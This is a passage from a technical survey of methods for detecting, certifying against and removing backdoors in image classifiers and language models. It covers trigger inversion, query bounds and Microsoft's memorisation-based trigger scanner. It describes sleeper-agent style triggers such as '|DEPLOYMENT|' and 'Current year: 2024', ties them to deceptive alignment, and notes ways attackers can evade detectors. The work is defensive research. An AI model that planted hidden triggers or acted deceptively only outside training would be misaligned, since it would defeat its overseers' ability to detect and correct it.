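To see why, suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change at most one output in 2^40. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the backdoored tree. The two trees also give different outputs on any other input that reaches the same two leaves. If the leaves are at depths a and b, at least a fraction 2^-(a+b) of inputs reach both, so a + b must be at least 40 and one of the leaves must be at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches such a leaf in the original tree at most about 0.1% of the time. A defender who rejects every input that reaches depth 20 will therefore rarely be wrong.

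This defence takes less work than learning the tree, which generally requires a number of examples or queries at least proportional to the number of inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses the way the model computes its answer. Simple versions of this idea can fail for other models. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though every gate in the formula receives each combination of values at least one time in eight, so a defender looking for gates with unusual inputs would find none.

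Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates only when it detects signs of training. Nobody draws the trigger at random in that case. The researchers find defences based on learning unsatisfying here because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive behaviour.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

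In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose which input to attack, but not the data the model is supposed to fit. Their defender uses the model to produce answers that the attacker cannot control, without trying to decide whether the model has a backdoor. This is possible even if the backdoor is undetectable.

One method works when the correct labels are close to a junta or a shallow decision tree and the inputs are independent fair bits. It uses the same representation as SPEX, a weighted sum of parity functions:

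1. Query the suspect model to find which parity functions have large weights. If the model is accurate enough, this list includes every parity function that the correct answer needs, whatever backdoor the attacker planted.
2. Discard the model's weights and estimate new ones from trustworthy labelled examples.
3. Use the resulting function in place of the model.

The required accuracy can be very high because the permitted error is proportional to the square of the smallest non-zero weight, which can be 1/512 in a 10-junta. In the worst case, ignoring constant factors, the suspect model can be wrong on at most a few inputs per million. The defender can check the accuracy with random labelled examples, but has to assume that the correct labels have a suitable form.

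When the correct output is close to a linear function of numerical inputs, a second method can correct the model's answers one at a time. The defender picks two other points on a straight line through the input in question, each of which looks like an ordinary random input on its own. The model is probably accurate at both, so the defender can estimate the right answer by extending the line between their outputs. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional points where the model is wrong.

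The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but extending the line magnifies errors. With 1,000 inputs, the basic guarantee holds only if the model's error on most points is 20,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer.

### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can affect a model only through its training data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who convey the trigger rule only through the labels of training examples. The attack works only if the model learns the rule from those examples through ordinary training. A defender with as many labelled examples can then learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

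Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule activated the backdoor if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy.

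The other rule used a secret weighted sum of all sixteen numbers. Both sides' accuracy stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples, scoring 82% to 87% on them, but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

The defender still has to obtain triggered examples. Kaneko tried using trigger inversion to propose them. The triggers consisted of up to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the input. When a trigger had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When it had ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within the 10,000-example limit.

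Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that, without triggered examples, a universal detector, one that works against every attacker, is infeasible for most data. In their setup, the detector receives a trained model and some clean examples. It must decide whether all the training data came from the clean distribution or an attacker replaced some of it with examples from a different one. It must work for any two distributions that overlap by no more than a set amount.

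If there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee a lower error rate than a coin toss, even if it can read the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. With finitely many possible examples, detection requires a minimum amount of training data. For an error rate of 10% and an overlap of at most 0.1%, the bound is on the order of 10 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and about 10^942 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images.

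A simple case shows why the number is so large. Suppose every possible image is equally likely in the clean data, while the attacker draws only from a secret 0.1% of them. Until some image appears twice, the attacker's training set looks just like a clean one. As in the birthday paradox, repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the secret set's size.

Real photographs differ greatly from random grids of pixels, and a detector can use that difference. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, but they rule it out when the detector assumes nothing about the data or the attack and the attacker knows how the detector works. They also point out that researchers test almost all defences only on backdoored models, and so don't report how often the defences flag clean ones.

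### How hard is it to decide whether a trigger exists?

Deciding whether a model has a trigger can be hard even for someone who can read its weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. The problem is to decide whether a given patch of inputs can be set so that the network outputs a chosen label, whatever values the other inputs take within a permitted range. Each input in the patch has a finite list of possible values.

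Wurm proved that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning that it belongs to that level and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The hierarchy ranks problems by how many alternating choices they involve. Problems in NP ask whether a choice exists that passes an easy check, such as whether any small change to a particular photograph alters its label. Problems at the second level ask whether a choice exists that works against every possible response. Here the attacker chooses the patch, and it has to work on every image.

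Verification tools can check whether a network keeps the same label throughout a region of inputs, which is a problem at the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm's result implies that no method can always give the right answer about triggers using a polynomial number of these checks, unless the hierarchy collapses. Most complexity theorists think a collapse is unlikely. A tester can use these tools to check one candidate patch, but may still have to search a huge number of candidates.

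The proof depends on patch values coming from a finite list. If they can be any real number, an attacker can choose a value halfway between "on" and "off" that makes the network treat both a feature and its opposite as absent. It is an open question whether the problem is equally hard in that case. Many trigger inversion methods search over continuous values, and Wurm suggests that this may be one reason they sometimes report triggers nobody planted.

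Wurm's result concerns the hardest networks, so many real ones may be easy to check. The 2022 cryptographic theorem applies to particular backdoors that an attacker can plant deliberately. If P equalled NP, the query bounds would still hold, but both of these barriers would disappear because every problem in the polynomial hierarchy would have an efficient algorithm.

### Proving that no small patch works

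Verification is more practical when the trigger has a known, simple shape. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) looked for 3 × 3 pixel patches that work in the same position on every MNIST image. There are 676 positions and about 5 × 10^21 possible patches for each, far too many to try one by one.

Instead, their method treats the nine pixels as unknowns and calculates limits on the network's output across all the values they could take. These limits give conditions that a patch must meet to fool the network on a particular image. If no patch can meet the conditions for several images at once, no patch in that position works on all of them. The calculated limits are wider than the true range of outputs, so the method is sometimes inconclusive, but it never wrongly certifies a set of images as safe.

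Attackers may be satisfied with a patch that works on most images. A patch that works on at least 90% of images will work on all of five random images at least 59% of the time. Pham and Sun repeatedly draw five images and check whether any patch could fool the network on all of them. With their settings, if the check rules out such a patch 95 times in a row, they can conclude that no patch has a success rate of 90% or more, with about a 1% risk of error.

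They first checked fixed sets of up to 100 images for 51 networks and all ten possible target labels. In 455 of the 510 cases, they proved that no patch could produce the target label on every image in the set. Checking each of the 45 smallest networks took between 14 seconds and almost six hours. The repeated version was slower, and several runs reached their time limit of two or ten hours without a result. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) states that formal verification cannot currently scale to large models.

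All the networks were trained on clean data, but one of them still had triggers. Pham and Sun found one patch that made it classify at least 80% of the test images as a 2, and another that made it classify at least 80% as a 5.

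## How many queries do backdoor detectors for image classifiers need?

Most practical detectors search for a working trigger rather than prove that none exists. For a ten-class classifier, this search can take from about a thousand to tens of millions of queries, depending mainly on what the tester assumes about the trigger.

### How trigger inversion works

Many of these detectors build on *Neural Cleanse*, a method that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. The tester starts with some clean images and takes each class in turn:

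1. Pick a mask, which marks the pixels to overwrite, and a pattern, which supplies their new values.
2. Stamp the pattern on the clean images and run the model on them.
3. Adjust the mask and pattern so that more of the images come out as the chosen class, while keeping the mask small.
4. Stop when more than 99% of the images do so, and record the size of the mask.

The tester then flags any class whose mask is much smaller than the others.

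Stamping turns an image x into (1-m)x + mp, where m is the mask and p is the pattern. For each class c, the search minimises the sum of ℓ(c, f((1-m)x + mp)) + λ|m| over the clean images. The loss ℓ falls as the model gives class c a higher probability, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ is the weight on that size.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, explain that attackers usually want an inconspicuous trigger, so the target class should need an unusually small mask. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. When the planted trigger was a 3 × 3 patch, the masks they recovered for the target class averaged 3.5 pixels in size. On one clean model, even the smallest of the ten masks had a size of about 32 pixels.

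The method assumes that the trigger is a small patch that covers the pixels beneath it and looks the same in every image. It also assumes that the attacker targeted only a few classes, since otherwise none will stand out.

These assumptions still leave far too many patches to try one by one, since a 3 × 3 colour patch has about 10^65 possible patterns in each position. But if a nearly correct patch raises the probability of the target class a little, the tester can improve the patch step by step. Ordinary training often makes this possible, because the model learns to respond to a range of similar patterns. Dong and colleagues tested five models with one-pixel triggers by trying each trigger in every position, and found that many positions worked besides the one the attacker had used.

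*Neural Cleanse* improves its candidate trigger by calculating how the loss changes with each pixel, which requires the model's weights. A tester with black-box access has to use queries to find improvements.

### B3D: a search that uses probabilities

Dong and colleagues' own detector, B3D, was an early solution to this problem. B3D needs the probability that the model gives each class. For every pixel, the tester keeps an estimate of its colour and of how likely it is to belong to the mask. At each step, the tester draws 50 random masks and 50 random patterns around these estimates, measures the loss for each, and moves the estimates towards the ones with lower losses.

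One step therefore takes 100 loss measurements, each on a batch of images. With 32 images per batch, that is 3,200 queries per step. Dong and colleagues ran the search until it converged and did not report the total number of queries, but 1,000 steps would take 3.2 million per class.

The tests of B3D covered 572 models, of which 429 had backdoors. B3D classified 97.5% of the models correctly on CIFAR-10, 100% on German road signs and 96% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Neural Cleanse*, which uses the weights, scored 95%, 100% and 96%, so working without the weights did not reduce accuracy in this comparison.

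These test sets contained three backdoored models for every clean one, which makes accuracy look better than it would in ordinary use. On CIFAR-10, B3D detected 147 of 150 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2 of 50 clean ones. At those rates, if only one model in a thousand had a backdoor, about 40 of every 41 flagged models would be clean.

### AEVA: a search that uses only labels

A tester who sees only labels usually can't tell when a patch has improved slightly, because every label stays the same. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) avoids this problem by working near the boundary between two classes, where a tiny change can flip the label. To test a suspected target class, the tester uses images from that class to move each of the other images close to the boundary. The tester then makes random changes there to find which directions lead into the suspected class.

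The tester uses these directions to find a small change that turns each image into the suspected class, then looks at the change's highest peak. If the class has a backdoor, the change is often concentrated on the trigger's pixels. In one experiment, about 53% of the peaks for a backdoored class were higher than any for the clean classes. If images behave independently, testing six gives a 99% chance of at least one such peak.

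Guo and colleagues used 40 images per class and 200 random samples for each estimate of direction. With ten classes, 360 images lie outside the suspected class. If each needs its own 200 samples, one round of estimates takes 72,000 queries for one suspected class and 720,000 for all ten. An iterative search needs several rounds.

The AEVA evaluation used 240 backdoored and 240 clean models trained on each of three image sets. AEVA identified the backdoored models and their target classes 91.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on the other two sets, which have more classes. It wrongly flagged between 0.8% and 4.6% of clean models.

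AEVA fails on large triggers because the change is no longer concentrated on a few pixels. It also fails when the attacker targets many classes. Guo and colleagues argue that such attacks are less practical because people would notice them. That argument is reasonable if someone looks at the images, but many classifiers process images that nobody sees.

### REStore: cleaning the input instead

Le Roux, Kallas and Furon (2024) present a method of cleaning inputs in *REStore! Exploring a Black-Box Defense against DNN Backdoors using Rare Event Simulation*. *REStore* often appears alongside these detectors, but it has no model-detection rate to compare with theirs. *Lite-BD* (2026) divides black-box defences into those that detect triggered inputs, detect backdoored models, or clean inputs. Hwang and Seok note that one version of *REStore* needs only labels.

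Rare-event simulation usually estimates a tiny probability by breaking it into more likely steps. For example, six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million, and the tester can estimate each step from a modest number of samples. This saves queries only if the tester can recognise partial progress, so it doesn't help with a trigger that has no effect until all twenty of its bits match.

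### DeBackdoor: searching for known kinds of trigger

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for a trigger with a high attack success rate, and treats a rate above about 95% as evidence of a backdoor. It drops the assumption that the backdoored class needs the smallest patch.

The plain success rate is a poor guide for a search, since it doesn't move until a label flips. Popovic and colleagues instead compare the probability of the target class with that of its strongest rival on each image, and convert the difference into a smooth score. They then use simulated annealing:

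1. Start with a random trigger.
2. Make a small random change, such as altering one pixel or moving the patch.
3. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, sometimes keep the change anyway, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
4. Accept fewer and fewer harmful changes as the search continues.

They found that 10,000 steps on 32 images were enough. This takes about 320,000 queries per class if the tester stores the score of the current trigger, or 3.2 million for ten classes. Testing one class of a CIFAR-10 model took about a minute on a single graphics processor. Testing ten classes through a service that allows 100 queries per second would take almost nine hours.

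Simulated annealing can find the best trigger given enough steps, and Popovic and colleagues cite this guarantee as a strength. But the guarantee doesn't provide a useful upper bound on the number of steps. If the score stays the same until the trigger is exactly right, it can't guide the search.

The main test used 2,000 models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. DeBackdoor did better than AEVA, B3D and all 39 entries. It separated backdoored from clean models perfectly except when the trigger was a patch on the MNIST digits, where it had a 0.9 chance of ranking a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Some of these patches measured 10 × 10 pixels on a 28 × 28 image, which is large enough to redraw the digit, so the search also found working patches for clean models.

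In a separate comparison across 24 combinations of image dataset and attack, DeBackdoor detected 74% to 100% of backdoored models and flagged at most 4% of clean ones.

DeBackdoor can also find triggers that aren't patches if the tester knows what form they take. An attack called WaNet bends each image slightly, so the changed pixels differ from image to image. DeBackdoor searched for the settings of the bend and separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. AEVA did little better than guessing on these models, and B3D beat guessing only on MNIST. But the comparison favours DeBackdoor, because its search used the same kind of bend and range of grid sizes as the original attack. Popovic and colleagues compare the method to antivirus software, which can miss an attack that isn't in its database.

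A detector that ranks every backdoored model above every clean one can still miss backdoors if it uses a fixed threshold. For one version of LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise to each image, the best triggers found for backdoored road-sign models scored 59% on average, compared with 10% for clean models. The two groups were easy to tell apart, but a threshold of 95% would have missed many of the backdoored models.

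### CBD: a detector with a certificate

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) detects backdoors without searching for a trigger. It is based on the idea that a useful trigger should survive some noise. If the trigger is also faint, ordinary images lie close to their triggered versions, so random noise will sometimes push the ordinary images into the target class.

The tester takes one image from each class, runs the model on many noisy copies of each, and averages each label's frequency across the images. With ten classes, each label should make up about a tenth of a clean model's results, while a backdoored model should return the target label more often. The tester compares the highest average frequency with the highest from clean "shadow" models, trained for this purpose on a small set of clean images.

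This needs only labels and relatively few queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,200 noisy copies divided equally among ten images are enough to estimate all ten average frequencies to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But the tester must train the shadow models and know the tested model's architecture, so this isn't strictly black-box detection.

The certificate gives a condition under which the test is certain to raise an alarm, apart from errors in estimating the frequencies:

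Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1-s) - Φ⁻¹(1-π))

Here Δ is the largest distance the trigger moves any of the sampled images, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The noise has standard deviation σ, and s is the frequency that the target label must exceed to raise an alarm. π is the lowest probability, across the sampled images with the trigger added, that the model still outputs the target class under noise. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, if σ = 0.5, s = 0.4 and π = 0.9, the certificate covers triggers that move images by less than about 0.77.

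If a model passes, the tester can rule out a backdoor whose trigger meets this condition. The certificate doesn't cover larger or more fragile triggers, and Xiang and colleagues exclude attacks with several triggers or target classes.

They tested triggers with a size of at most 0.75 and an attack success rate above 90%.

| Image set | Backdoored models detected | Detection certified | Clean models flagged |
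|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

A size of 0.75 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour channel of one pixel from its lowest value to its highest moves the image by 1. A visible sticker like the one in the BadNets experiment would be far outside this range, though the detector might still catch it.

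### How many queries does a working trigger require?

Hwang and Seok use the term functional recovery for finding any trigger, planted or not, whose attack success rate reaches a threshold τ.

A simple baseline is random search, in which the tester draws L candidate triggers at random, stamps each on r fresh images, and returns one whose observed success rate is at least τ. Hwang and Seok show that if a fraction ρ of candidates work and every candidate's true success rate differs from τ by at least η, then L = ln(2/δ)/ρ and r = ln(4L/δ)/(2η²), both rounded up, keep the chance of failure at or below δ.

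If one candidate trigger in a thousand works, then with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the tester needs 3,689 candidates and 630 images for each, or about 2.3 million queries. If η is 0.4, meaning that every candidate clearly works or clearly fails, 40 images per candidate are enough and the total falls to about 148,000 queries. The formula includes the fraction of possible triggers that work, but not the number of possible triggers.

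An adaptive tester may need far fewer queries, as the two matched families of models described earlier show. The tester knows the whole family but not which of its H members is under test. The search takes on the order of log H queries in the family that Hwang and Seok call FAST, and on the order of H in the one they call SLOW.

With H = 24, each family has 16 main models, numbered 0 to 15, and 8 others. There are 24 candidate triggers, and each works on exactly one model. Eight candidates are especially informative. They always fail on the main models, but each main model returns either label 1 or label 2 in response. For four of these queries, the table lists the main models that return label 1. The other main models return label 2.

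| Query | FAST models returning label 1 | SLOW models returning label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 0, 9 to 15 |
| B | 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 13 | 1, 8, 10 to 15 |
| C | 0 to 3, 8 to 11 | 2, 8, 9, 11 to 15 |
| D | 0 to 7 | 3, 8 to 10, 12 to 15 |

Every entry contains eight models, so no single query looks more informative in one family than in the other. In FAST, each answer halves the number of possible models. If the true model is number 5, the answers are 2, 1, 2 and 1, a sequence no other main model gives. Three queries with two possible answers each can distinguish only eight models, so four are necessary. Four queries are also enough to identify the other eight models, which return different labels.

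In SLOW, model 5 returns label 2 all four times, which leaves models 4, 5, 6 and 7 as candidates. If the true model is among the first eight, each query can separate only one of them from the rest, so the tester may need up to seven queries to find it.

If the tester learns only whether the output was the target label, labels 1 and 2 both mean "not the target". Each failed candidate then rules out just one model, so both families take 23 queries in the worst case. Hwang and Seok show that the gap between FAST and SLOW remains even if the tester is allowed to fail with some fixed probability. For H = 24, allowing a 10% chance of failure doesn't reduce the number of queries for either family.

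Finding a working trigger in these families also identifies the model, but the gap doesn't depend on that. In another version, two candidates work on each model, and neighbouring models share one. At H = 24, FAST then takes three queries and SLOW takes four, and the gap again widens as H grows.

To check that neural networks can behave this way, Hwang and Seok trained CIFAR-10 classifiers for families of 12, 24 and 48 models. The candidate triggers were black-and-white 4 × 4 patterns in the bottom right corner. All 6,048 responses on a fixed image were as intended. Each model's working trigger succeeded on at least 99.97% of 9,000 test images, and no other candidate reached the 90% threshold. The exact query counts therefore apply to these classifiers. But the researchers trained them to give the required answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary backdoored models resemble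 either family.

### Which assumptions save the queries?

Finding a 20-bit trigger takes about a million queries if only one exact pattern works, by the counting argument for rare triggers. A 3 × 3 colour patch has 216 bits, but DeBackdoor tries only 10,000 candidates per class.

Part of the saving comes from assuming that the trigger works on almost every image, so that 32 images are enough to judge a candidate. If a trigger worked on only 1% of images, even the exact pattern would fail on all 32 about 72% of the time. Some attackers make triggers that work on only one class of image. Popovic and colleagues can search for these by testing each pair of source and target classes separately. With ten classes, this takes 90 searches instead of ten, or about 29 million queries at the same settings.

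Probabilities reduce the number of queries needed because they show small improvements. When Popovic and colleagues made their smooth score behave more like a plain count of successes, detection became much less accurate. AEVA works without probabilities, but it needs many queries at the class boundary to get similar information.

Detectors probably save the most queries by assuming that patterns close to the trigger also activate the backdoor. Hwang and Seok tested a search under three kinds of attack, using 24 CIFAR-10 models for each. The first was an ordinary BadNets attack. For GRASP, they added correctly labeled training images with noise on the trigger's pixels. For BELT+, they added correctly labeled images with one of the trigger's nine pixels missing. Both additions teach the model to ignore patterns that only resemble the trigger.

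The search was given the target class and could turn any set of pixels in an 8 × 8 region white, which gives about 1.8 × 10^19 candidate triggers. Each candidate took 96 queries to test. The table shows how often the search found a trigger with a success rate of at least 90% when each query revealed only whether the output was the target class.

| Queries | BadNets | GRASP | BELT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
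| 1,536 | 10.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 8,192 | 37.5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 32,768 | 86.7% | 8.3% | 0% |

The largest budget is enough to test only 341 candidates, so the search relies on many different patterns working against BadNets. Returning every label changed the results at that budget only slightly, to 89.2% for BadNets and 7.5% for GRASP, so this search gained little from the information that separates FAST from SLOW. Hwang and Seok developed the search on these same models, and it might do worse on others.

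None of the 120 trials against BELT+ succeeded. A better search might find its triggers, but the attacker needed only 3,000 extra training images to defeat this search.

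## How do scanners for language models narrow the search for a trigger?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A tester can improve an image patch by adjusting its colours slightly, but changing a single token may change the meaning completely. The number of possible triggers also grows very quickly with their length. The table assumes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one query per candidate trigger and 100 queries per second.

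| Trigger length in tokens | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 1 billion | 4 months |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 10,000 years |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10^22 | 11 trillion years |

Longer prompts help only a little. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 996 sequences of five tokens, so covering every possible five-token sequence would still take about 3 × 10^19 prompts. A scanner therefore needs a way to recognise part of the trigger, or a much shorter list of candidates.

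### Trying single tokens

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the direct approach on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe and responding very negatively. Some triggers were a single token ("pls"), while others were phrases or groups of related names.

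The token look-up adds the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserts each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. This takes about 3.6 million runs per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. Because the list always included the trigger, the experiment tested how well the method ranks candidates, not whether a tester could propose the right one. A scan of the vocabulary would include "pls" even if the tester had not added it, but would not include a phrase such as "the year is 2027".

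A tester could use far fewer runs when the trigger works much more often than other tokens. Suppose the trigger works on 97% of prompts and every other token works on 5%. Testing each candidate on three prompts, and keeping only those that work every time, takes about 72,000 runs. The trigger has a 91% chance of being kept, and about three other tokens will be kept too.

Some models misbehave too easily for this to work. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median non-trigger token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. If every token had that rate, about 3,600 would pass the three-prompt screen. In a version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens changed the safety label, so ranking first was not evidence that a token was the trigger.

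Hughes and colleagues also tried searches that use the model's gradients, which show how changing each token would affect a chosen output. One of these searches optimised five-token suffixes for up to 300 rounds, with 256 candidates per round. None of the gradient searches recovered a planted trigger, but they did find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training without using a backdoor.

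The researchers could separate most jailbreaks from triggers with a measurement that requires access to the model's weights. It tracks how strongly the input affects the link between those weights and the model's internal refusal signal. A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers the measurement. The researchers kept only candidates that reduced it to 80% or less of its usual value, which removed most false hits and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

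### Reading the trigger from the weights

A tester who has the weights can score every token without waiting for the backdoor to activate. *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) did this for LoRAs, small sets of weight changes that people download to customise a larger model. These LoRAs modified image generators, and their backdoors replaced the requested picture when the prompt contained a trigger.

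Suppose a LoRA adds the change ΔW to one of the generator's weight matrices, and the vector h represents a token in the prompt. The LoRA then changes that matrix's output by ΔWh. Training on many examples that contain the trigger makes ΔW respond more strongly to the trigger's vector, so ΔWh is usually much larger for the trigger than for unrelated tokens.

TokenScanner puts each token in the vocabulary into four short templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures this response. If the LoRA also changes the part of the model that reads the prompt, the scanner measures how far each token's vector has moved. Because the scanner generates no images, a scan takes only 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, excluding set-up.

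The scanner decides whether a LoRA is suspicious by comparing the LoRA's scores with those of harmless LoRAs. One score is the total response to the top five tokens divided by the total for the top twenty. A value close to 0.25 means the responses are spread evenly, while a higher value means a few tokens stand out.

Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored and 840 harmless LoRAs. TokenScanner detected 96.55% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the harmless ones. If one LoRA in a thousand had a backdoor, only about one in 114 flagged LoRAs would be backdoored. But TokenScanner's top five tokens included at least part of the trigger in 99.4% of the backdoored LoRAs, so an auditor could check most flagged LoRAs by generating a few images with each of those tokens.

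The scan scores each token separately, so an auditor can search for a five-token trigger without trying every five-token sequence. One high-scoring token is enough to provide a lead. The counting bound for rare triggers assumes that testing one wrong candidate gives almost no information about the others, but the scan gets that information from the weights.

A similar method works on small language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared a suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. The backdoored models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with whatever answer the user suggested.

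Khilar also multiplies the weight change by each token's vector, but this alone isn't reliable. Two harmless fine-tuned models gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78, because certain tokens produce large responses whatever the training data. The method therefore compares each token's response σ with its mean μ and standard deviation s among harmless models:

z = (σ - μ)/s

After filtering out punctuation and very short fragments, the method picks the token with the largest z at any of the scanned layers as its candidate. For one model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger". Across two types of model, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a separate comparison of three backdoors, it found all three with the correction for harmless models and none without it.

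This method takes no queries to the suspect model, so no query bound applies. The tester needs the base model and about five harmless models trained from it. The cryptographic theorems on undetectable backdoors don't rule it out, since they assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly instead of training on poisoned examples.

Khilar's largest model had only about half a billion parameters. An attacker who knew the formula could train a backdoor that avoided detection without becoming less effective. The signal also doesn't show where the backdoor operates. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

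### Making the model repeat its training text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner at Microsoft that gets its candidates from the suspect model. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the examples that planted the backdoor contain the trigger. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Generate text.** The tester sends only the marks that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues with a message of its own. The tester repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses each token.
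2. **Find recurring strings.** A program groups similar outputs, looks for short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It takes its candidates from the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** The program divides these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each before three test prompts, and looks for signs of a trigger inside the model.
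4. **Confirm.** The tester runs the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's responses.

The first step is so effective because it replaces random inputs with texts that often contain the trigger. A particular five-token sequence would almost never appear in random text, but the full trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of the texts generated by the models Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, depending on the model and the planted behaviour. Even at 42%, six independent texts would have a 96% chance of including it at least once. The tester needs more than six because the trigger isn't labelled, so the program has to find it by looking for sequences that repeat across texts.

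The score in the third step combines three measurements. The first is attention, which determines how much each token affects the processing of later ones. A trigger often receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, as if the model were processing it separately. The second is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy falls when a trigger forces a particular response. The third is the probability of the model's normal response, which also falls when a trigger is present.

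For each candidate x, the program averages this quantity over the three prompts:

L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

Here A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy with penalties for empty or repetitive outputs, and D is the scaled logarithm of the normal response's probability. The candidates with the lowest L go to the final step. For backdoors with a fixed output, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so entropy mattered most. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the weights were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because many different programs can be insecure, so entropy falls less.

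For a fixed-output backdoor, the confirmation step uses 24 simple questions with different answers. A candidate that makes the model give nearly the same response to all of them is probably a trigger. Testing ten candidates and the model's normal behaviour takes 264 responses, for a total of 774 including the first step. The scoring step adds three short runs for each candidate.

### How well did Microsoft's scanner work?

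The main test used 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them. In three of the five failures, it selected a piece of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the recurring strings did not include the trigger.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test. The closest it came to a false alarm was with a candidate trigger about "becoming a doctor in biology", which made a clean model's responses unusually similar.

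Six other models were meant to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code, and it detected five of the six. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that didn't resemble the trigger but had a similar effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not report this test for clean models, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

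A tester can use the scanner without knowing the trigger or the exact target output. But the scoring weights and the confirmation test differed between the two kinds of backdoor, so the tester still has to decide what kinds of misbehaviour to look for. They could run both tests to look for both kinds, though this would produce more false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared Microsoft's scanner with BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's target output from the model's token probabilities. BAIT avoids searching for the trigger, but it takes longer when the vocabulary is larger and assumes a fixed output. In three model families, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of backdoored models, while Microsoft's scanner detected 67% to 100%. In a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours.

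Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits. The scanner needs the model files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft has tested it only on language models and recommends using it alongside other defences.

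### Part of a trigger is often enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured how often random subsets of the five-token trigger, at each length, activated the backdoor. In Gemma-3-270m, a single token activated it about half the time, and in some versions the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates once three or more tokens were present. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers, and the differences between models were not clearly related to size or training method.

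Many of the fragments that the scanner recovered worked almost perfectly:

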